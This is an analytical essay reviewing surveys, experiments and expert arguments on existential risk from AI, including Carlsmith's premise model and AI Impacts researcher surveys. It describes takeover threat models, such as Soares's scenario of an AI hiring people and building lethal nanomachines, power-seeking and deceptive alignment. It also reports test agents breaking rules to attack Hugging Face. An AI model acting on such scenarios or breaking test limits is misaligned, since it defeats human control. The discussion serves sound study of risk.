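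Answers also vary between surveys that use almost the same question. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a campaign group's summary, gives the Observatory's figure for the Netherlands and the UK as 19%, about twice the British figure from Elsey and Moss. Both samples came from Prolific, but Elsey and Moss weighted theirs and did not count "computers" as AI. The survey dates may also differ.

In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Observatory's post about the December 2025 survey, Otto calls the survey "a rough measurement method" and admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves. Careless answers probably lower the figure, because somebody who types nonsense counts as unaware. The Observatory is also a campaigning organisation with an interest in showing that its message is getting through, and its staff choose which answers count. The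 published rule for counting answers has stayed the same, so any resulting bias should affect the reported level of awareness more than the trend.

A subtler problem is that respondents can give only three answers. In December 2022 the Covid pandemic was still fresh in people's minds. As that memory fades, fewer people may write "pandemic" and more may have room for AI. Elsey and Moss suspected a similar effect among supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK, who tended to name AI most often. They were much less likely to name climate change, which left them a free answer.

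Despite these problems, a rise from 7% to 34% is too large to dismiss. It is also surprising, because Americans expressed about as much concern in 2026 as in 2023 when Pew and YouGov asked them about AI directly. The most natural explanation is that the group of people willing to express concern has not grown much, but more of them now think of AI without being prompted. Nobody has followed the same people over time to check this.

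The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026 may have caused the latest rise, but this is conjecture. No survey took place between December 2025 and August 2026, so the increase could have happened before the summer began. Jacob Coxon's resignation can't have contributed, because it came in September.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Surveys like these can't show what changes people's minds, because too many things happen between one round and the next. In an experiment, researchers can show different material to different groups and compare their answers.

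Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used this method to test the "distraction hypothesis", a common complaint that warnings of human extinction make people stop paying attention to harms that are already happening, such as biased software and misinformation. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

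The researchers ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

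Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On average, this is equivalent to about one person in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Of the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance, three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true.

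The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the first, people who had read about existential threats also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. The only result that clearly pointed to distraction came from the second, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its estimate was an increase of 0.11, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a drop as large as the one in the second experiment looks unlikely.

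Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two kinds as about equal. It's hard to see how someone who had pictured the end of humanity could consider it no more significant than job losses or misinformation. Perhaps they had already rated the immediate harms near the top of the scale, or perhaps they took "catastrophic" to mean only "very bad".

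These participants also came from Prolific, and they answered right after a single short exposure to a few headlines, which may have less effect than years of news coverage. Individuals' worries also differ from institutions' priorities, because a person can rate two harms as equally serious, while a parliament has limited time and a research funder has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, concluding that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

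### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

A much longer exposure had a larger effect, but on a very unusual group. At a public event at Harvard University in March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, talked about the book for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

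*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on anonymous surveys of the audience before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers for 89 of them.

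The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change sound bigger than it was, because the median can only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

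The movement depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One person had heard nothing. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it means very little. The pattern in the other groups is stronger and makes sense, since people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again.

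These results don't represent the general public. The attendees chose to spend an evening at a talk about a book whose title is about everyone dying, and the median attendee arrived believing that existential catastrophe was about 50% likely. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. In a 2024 survey of undergraduates at Harvard, which hosted the talk, only about 40% did.

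Self-selection would matter less if the aim were only to measure how the event changed the people in the room, but that measurement has problems too. The matched results leave out about half the audience, and people whom the talk annoyed may have been less willing to fill in a second survey. There was no control group. Attendees who saw the same question again just after hearing the speaker's case may have felt some pressure to answer as he would, although anonymity should have reduced it. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

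### Which messages people find compelling

Campaigners who want the public to act on AI disagree about whether to talk about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

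Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

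The researchers think that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience. The test didn't examine any of these explanations. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for them because it also dealt with mass death, yet it influenced public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. This answer is reasonable, but it relies only on the third explanation, because the film was full of reminders of death.

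The scores are relative, so a message can come last and still worry people. Each theme had only three messages, so one poorly scoring message can greatly lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about a chatbot therapist, and without it the average was neutral. The existential risk messages may also have been weak examples.

The test measured which messages people said they found compelling, not whether their concern changed or whether they later signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. This weakens the claim that messages about jobs will mobilise people. The lead author and one colleague work at the Seismic Foundation and use its polling to support the strategy, so an independent replication would be valuable.

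The paper also stated in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. The Observatory's figure rose to 24% the following month. Both can be true if more people have extinction in mind but still find other messages more persuasive.

### What people understand about AI

People need at least a rough idea of how modern AI works to understand the case for worrying about loss of control, and many probably have the wrong idea. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research in August 2025. In the survey, 45% thought that ChatGPT answers a question by looking up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses.

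A language model composes its answer piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from enormous amounts of text. It is understandable to think that the model looks its answers up, since many chatbots can also search the web. But this mistake, like the mistake of thinking that developers write the answers, leads people to expect the wrong dangers. If programmers had written every response in advance, they could remove a harmful one by deleting it, and it would be hard to see how the system could pursue aims that nobody had given it.

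When Americans think of AI, they mostly think of products they can use. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). Few people think first of films when asked about AI in general, but films may matter more when a question mentions extinction.

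People's confidence in their understanding of AI is a poor guide to what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. The share who said they understood the basics of how AI works had risen from 50% in late 2024 to 59%. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%, about what they would get by guessing at random if they had to answer every question. Among people who use AI daily, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

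The share of people worried about AI barely differed either, at half of all adults and 48% of daily users. Using AI seems to make people feel that they understand it without making them much better informed or less worried. But the survey compares different people at one time, so it can't show what happens to someone who starts using AI.

People who know more about AI may be more concerned about it. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found that people who scored high on a knowledge test were more likely to acknowledge the risks of advanced AI and to want strict regulation. People who merely claimed expertise, or who used AI often, had views closer to those of the low scorers. The institute campaigns for such regulation, and its choice of questions could affect who counts as knowledgeable. In the Harvard survey, by contrast, people who had heard a lot about existential risk gave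 roughly the same probabilities before the talk as those who had heard little, though all of them had been interested enough to attend.

The best evidence on how people expect AI to cause harm comes from an open question in a June 2025 survey of Americans. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 57% rated the risks to society as high. Pew asked this group for their main reason, and the most common answer (27%) was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy. Another 18% cited concerns about damage to accurate information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other malicious uses.

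The 17% who mentioned control make up about 10% of all adults, and not all of them meant that AI would escape human control. One man in his sixties wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a worry about governments. So most people who rate the risk as high are not thinking mainly of the argument that led researchers to warn of extinction.

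## What experts argue about

Researchers who warn of extinction mostly mean loss of control, and on that subject the experts are very far apart. Grey and Segerie list probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI that twelve well-known people have given:

| Person | Role | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of MIRI | over 95% |
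| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 46% |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | AI pioneer | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin | Co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain | 10% |
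| Yann LeCun | AI pioneer | under 0.01% |
| Marc Andreessen | Technology investor | 0% |

The figures come from Wikipedia, PauseAI and other secondary sources, so some may be out of date. They also don't all refer to the same event. In a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The list uses the 46% figure, and using the 22% figure instead would make him seem about half as worried.

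The reasons behind the numbers are more useful, since some of them can be checked.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that AI can exceed human abilities, that engineers can't inspect a neural network's plans, and that the goals an AI learned in training will no longer be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself.

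Engineers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it. Many different goals could produce the same high-scoring behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get good ratings may act alike for years, until the second can seize control of the ratings.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it explains why the AI in these scenarios doesn't have to hate anyone to be dangerous. Philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical results that support the idea. Even a correct theorem about most possible goals wouldn't show that a trained AI would seek power, because training doesn't pick goals at random. But the idea doesn't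 depend on theorems, since people with very different aims all find money useful.

The last step of the case is that the AI would win. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) argues that high-quality thinking is the main thing an AI needs to gain decisive power. In this scenario, a system with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making RNA. It could then build tiny machines that spread silently until they are in every human's bloodstream, and kill everyone at once. Soares also expects such abilities to arrive abruptly, because solving 90% of the design problem doesn't produce machines with 90% of the effect.

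Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose report Soares was reviewing, replied that most technologies start out bad and improve. In 1903, powered planes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. He also found it harder to imagine how one AI could overpower the world without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Soares considered those abilities more than enough and saw little reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would have them.

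I think the weakest part of the case for near-certain catastrophe is the claim that an AI could design deadly molecular machines by reasoning alone, without years of failed experiments. Living cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone could design new ones this way. This is a reason to doubt a risk estimate of 95%, but 10% is still plausible, since an AI might also gain power by more ordinary means.

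### A danger that nobody can measure

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves, and that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He had earlier told CNN that people who give such probabilities are making a wild guess. He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos that an AI could cause just by talking to people as routes to disaster, and his argument does not depend on nanomachines.

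Bengio worries most about AI systems that act instead of only answering. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". International Business Times also reports that he compared AI with climate change, saying people had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI. Christiano belongs in this group too, despite his much higher number from 2023, because he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term without giving a probability.

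LeCun and other critics dismiss the percentages as gut feelings. Hinton has admitted that they are, so the criticism does little to weaken his position. Even a rough estimate can justify action. If engineers told an airline that a plane's chance of crashing was somewhere between 1% and 20%, the airline would ground it without asking for a better estimate.

The harder objection is that ignorance alone doesn't justify putting the risk as high as 1%. Nobody knew exactly what the first mobile phones would lead to either. Hinton therefore needs a reason to think AI is different, and his is that AI may become smarter than its makers and act on its own. Other experts dispute whether this will happen soon.

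### A normal technology, or the wrong one

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may transform the world but expect this to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Similarly, a hospital can't use even a very capable model until it has tested the model, changed its own procedures and worked out who is liable for mistakes.

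This slowness gives people time to fix problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that an AI has power only if people hand it over or fail to guard it. They therefore want ordinary protections such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access, and they object to basing policy on probabilities of doom.

The normal-technology view fits hospitals and factories well, but it fits AI companies less well because they can use a new model for their own research on the day it finishes training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so no customer had to adopt them first. Defenders of the view can answer that the attack exploited weaknesses that better security would have closed, and that people did contain it.

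Other sceptics doubt that today's methods will produce human-level systems. LeCun argues that language models learn mostly from text and so lack a working model of the physical world, which they would need to plan as well as an animal does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. If they are right, a chatbot's fluency is weak evidence of how close we are to superintelligence.

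But this argument is about when the danger will arrive and in which kind of system. LeCun wants to build human-level AI by another method. He thinks its designers could give it safe objectives, and that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with that last point, but they expect a system to take power because power is useful, whatever its goals are. Someone can also doubt current models and still worry about them, as Marcus did when he signed the 2023 pause letter.

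### Present harms, and harm that adds up

Some researchers think the whole discussion focuses on the wrong subject. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models responded to the pause letter by saying that the harms from AI are already here and come from the choices of companies that deploy it. They wanted regulation that makes those companies disclose what they do and holds them accountable for it.

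The main advantage of focusing on present harms is that people can measure the results. A regulator can count wrongful arrests from face recognition, change a rule and count again, but nobody can test a policy against extinction this way. However, how easily a harm can be measured has no bearing on how large it is. If the chance of extinction is 5%, a policy that ignored it would be a terrible mistake even if it ended biased hiring. Both sides could support independent audits and legal liability, which would help against both kinds of harm.

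The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has shown one way the two concerns can be connected. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes one sudden disaster, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each weaken society a little and make the others worse, until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

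A story that Grey and Segerie adapt from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell illustrates this. A steel company lets software choose its suppliers. Automated suppliers quote a price in seconds and human ones take hours, so within months the software buys only from automated firms. Managers can't follow thousands of decisions a day, so they automate their own jobs too. If a government insists on human approval, its industry moves abroad. By the time most people see the problem, the automated firms run the power grid and the food supply, and switching them off would itself be a catastrophe.

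In this scenario, nobody builds a system that tries to take over, which challenges the view that alignment is all there is to safety. The scenario's weakness is that it takes many years, so governments and voters would have many chances to change course and would have to fail every time. It is also hard to say when a series of bad decades becomes an existential catastrophe, so a probability for this scenario would be even vaguer than the one for a takeover.

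### Four questions behind the positions

Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, whether developers can trust the goals it learns, whether institutions will react in time, and how much power intelligence brings.

AI has often progressed faster than expected. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles designed so that memorisation would not help, models took four years to go from 0% to 5%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, and later models have scored higher.

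Grey and Segerie see a persistent pattern of underestimation, but one of their examples is weaker than they suggest. Steinhardt also made forecasts for 2023, and the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, slightly below what he expected, so forecasters can apparently learn from being wrong.

The most important claim in 2026 comes from an industry insider, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September that AI was improving itself "faster than we thought". Outsiders can't easily check this. Rising test scores are still evidence against the view that current methods would stall early. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that scores would rise slowly.

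**Goals.** The Hugging Face attack showed that developers can't rely on training to keep agents within the limits of a test. It is much weaker evidence that the agents were seeking power, because a system can break rules to finish a task without having any further goal. The difference may not matter much to someone whose files the system breaks into, but the argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on it.

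Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence is worrying because he leads that work. Others think the problem is smaller. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists a prize for an essay by David Wheaton, who puts the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals, at under 1% by default. Another prize went to Michael Cohen, who argued that systems that learn by imitating people probably don't pose an existential risk. Both wrote before companies had agents that could work for hours without supervision.

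**Institutions.** People sometimes turn away from profitable technologies. Carlsmith points to nuclear power, which several countries cut back after accidents, and to human cloning. Grey and Segerie add the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that saved the ozone layer, but note that it had clear scientific agreement and that companies had substitutes for the banned chemicals. AI has no such agreement or substitutes, and it is developing faster.

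An accident in the summer of 2026 frightened people without killing them, which is about the best warning anyone could hope for. A few months is too short a time to tell whether the reaction will last. The earlier record is poor, since thousands of people asked the major laboratories to pause in 2023 and none did.

The evidence is thinnest on whether AI systems could take power. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, found that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity. Coxon and Hubinger said much the same about present models in September. Agents can now do real damage through computers, and Carlsmith lists other routes to power, including bribing people, blackmailing them and steering politics. But he notes that developing new technology often requires laboratories, workers and time, which a clever plan can't replace.

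### How Carlsmith turned an argument into a number

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is the best-known attempt to get from questions like these to a probability. Carlsmith made the report public in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems with three properties: they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.

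He then breaks the argument into six premises about the world before 2070. He gives each premise a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
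| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

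The two 40% estimates reduce the total most. For premise 3, Carlsmith thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems and that training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a lot, but he feared systems that hide their aims and companies that deploy risky products to keep up with rivals. For premise 5, he stressed that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humanity permanently losing control.

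The estimate also depends on how the premises are worded. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises but replaces premise 3 with the claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. The new premise is easier to believe than the original, because one badly trained system would make it true even if safe systems were no harder to build. A reader who put a probability on the new premise and kept the same probabilities for the others would get a higher overall estimate of the risk.

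In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises in his note. Raising premise 1 to 100% would bring the product of the probabilities only to 7.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about at least one later step.

Small changes in the inputs can produce very different results. Someone who gives each of the six premises a probability of 50% gets a result of 1.6%, while someone who gives each 80% gets 26%. At 95% each, the result is 74%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he considered defensible, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

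Other people who used his framework got other answers. In the Alignment Newsletter, the safety researcher Rohin Shah reports a result of 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. Soares used a shorter version that Carlsmith had written, with three premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
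| Unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| Product | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. His faster timeline accounts for a factor of only 1.3, his view that safe systems are harder to build for 2.7, and his view that unsafe systems are more able to defeat humanity for 4.8. So the two disagree most about whether people could stop a misaligned AI, and much less about when it will arrive.

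### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for a mistake people make when they estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, because few people will give a step a probability as high as 98%. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Premise 5 is about a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. Someone living in that world would probably have much less faith in human control than a reader filling in a questionnaire today.

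Carlsmith accepted that both biases were possible. He checked his estimate with the three-premise version, which also gave about 5%, but he had spent so long with the six premises that the agreement doesn't prove much. Some disasters do require a long chain of events, and in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, by hiding how many things must go wrong.

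His premises also leave out other routes to catastrophe. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives to do so. If his six probabilities are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, and he would have added a percentage point or two for these other routes. He did not count catastrophes in which people misuse an obedient AI.

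In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a deeper objection, about what happens by default. Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, so humanity survives unless six things happen. Lifland thinks people should ask how to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because humanity still has work to do before it is safe.

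The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the same contrast between Carlsmith, in whose model catastrophe requires several conditions to all hold, and Soares, for whom any one of several is enough. If humanity must get five things right to avoid catastrophe and has an independent 80% chance with each, it gets all five right only 33% of the time, so the risk is 67%. In Carlsmith's form, six premises at 80% each gave a risk of 26%. Moderate-sounding inputs can therefore produce a low or a high number, depending on whether catastrophe or safety requires several things to all happen.

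Extinction needs several things to go wrong, but each can go wrong in several ways. A good model would have to include both facts, so neither form is right in general.

### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argued that multiplying single best guesses makes the risk look too high. According to Schukraft, his essay won a third prize in the 2023 contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

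Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves full or partial experts. He asked for the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, but assumed that human-level AI gets built and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. When he asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, the average was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimates were higher in both cases, as one would expect if splitting the argument into steps lowers estimates, but these gaps are small next to the gap between Carlsmith and Soares.

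Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord developed to estimate the number of alien civilisations. For each premise, he picked one respondent's answer at random. He then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%, and just over half of them were below 3%.

The results cluster at the low end because the probabilities are multiplied rather than added, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and a further answer of 100% leaves the result at 1.3%.

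The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't make the risk 1.6%. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, which gives tiny values great influence. The geometric mean of 1% and 50% is about 7%, but someone equally likely to face either risk has a 25.5% chance of disaster, which is the ordinary mean. Bates reports that about 5% of his simulated worlds had a risk of at least 50%. Those worlds alone add at least about 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary mean of all his simulations was about 9.6%.

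His method also assumes that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated. If an optimist gives all six premises 10% and a pessimist gives them all 90%, the optimist's answers multiply to one in a million and the pessimist's to 53%, so a person who trusts them equally should say about 27%. But if we pick each answer at random from one or the other, the average result is only 1.6%, because most combinations mix low and high answers, which neither person did. When Bates multiplied each real respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose to about 17%.

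He was right that a single average can hide two different situations. If most of the probability comes from a minority of very dangerous worlds, finding out which kind we live in is worth a lot of effort. He thought researchers would learn most by studying whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. His experts put the chance of failing to contain it at 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and no other question divided them as much.

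## Surveys of AI researchers

Yudkowsky and LeCun are well known partly because their views are extreme, so their probabilities are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. But about nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and on other questions a change of wording moved the answers by decades.

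### Who takes part

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 it has included four more venues.

For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, 2,052 people replied, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026.

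Respondents estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They separately estimated when machines will be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations | Median chance of extinction or similar |
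|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 22% | 2061 | 2139 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Most of the dates up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Katja Grace leads AI Impacts. The 2139 date comes from Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2017), a blog post about the 2016 round. The 5% for 2016 comes from a slightly different question, which asked about an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

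The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed in the six years before 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out that year, and the researchers seem to have been as surprised as everyone else. The combined dates also hide wide disagreement. Slate Star Codex notes that in 2016 several experts were almost certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

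### The questions about extinction

No respondent answers every question in the AI Impacts survey. Most questions go to a random group of between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets the survey cover more subjects without becoming too long. Because the groups are random, each should resemble the respondents as a whole.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers objections to the 2023 round, reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some people have mistakenly thought that most respondents skipped the questions on extinction.

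The main question asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three versions:

- The general version gives "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no deadline. In 2023, about half of the respondents got this one.
- The loss-of-control version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again without a deadline.
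- The 100-year version is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

All respondents also get a separate question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the general version.

Grace and her colleagues included disempowerment because they wanted to count futures in which humanity is effectively finished although some people are still alive. But if a respondent answers 10%, nobody can tell how much of that is for literal extinction. Grace suspects the share is low, since some respondents commented that they had other catastrophes in mind. Journalists tend to drop the distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 round as all variations on a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, which is not what the researchers had estimated.

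### What they answered in December 2024

On the general version, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio also reports that, across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 75%. The median is 10% and the mean is 18.3%, as in the real survey. If the most worried researcher had answered 95% instead, the mean would rise to 20.3% and the median would stay at 10%. Nobody can answer less than 0%, so the least worried researchers can't pull the mean down nearly as far as the most worried ones can pull it up.

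The median better describes a typical researcher's view. The mean is more useful to someone who wants a single probability and thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, but it is more sensitive to a few answers of 90% given without much thought.

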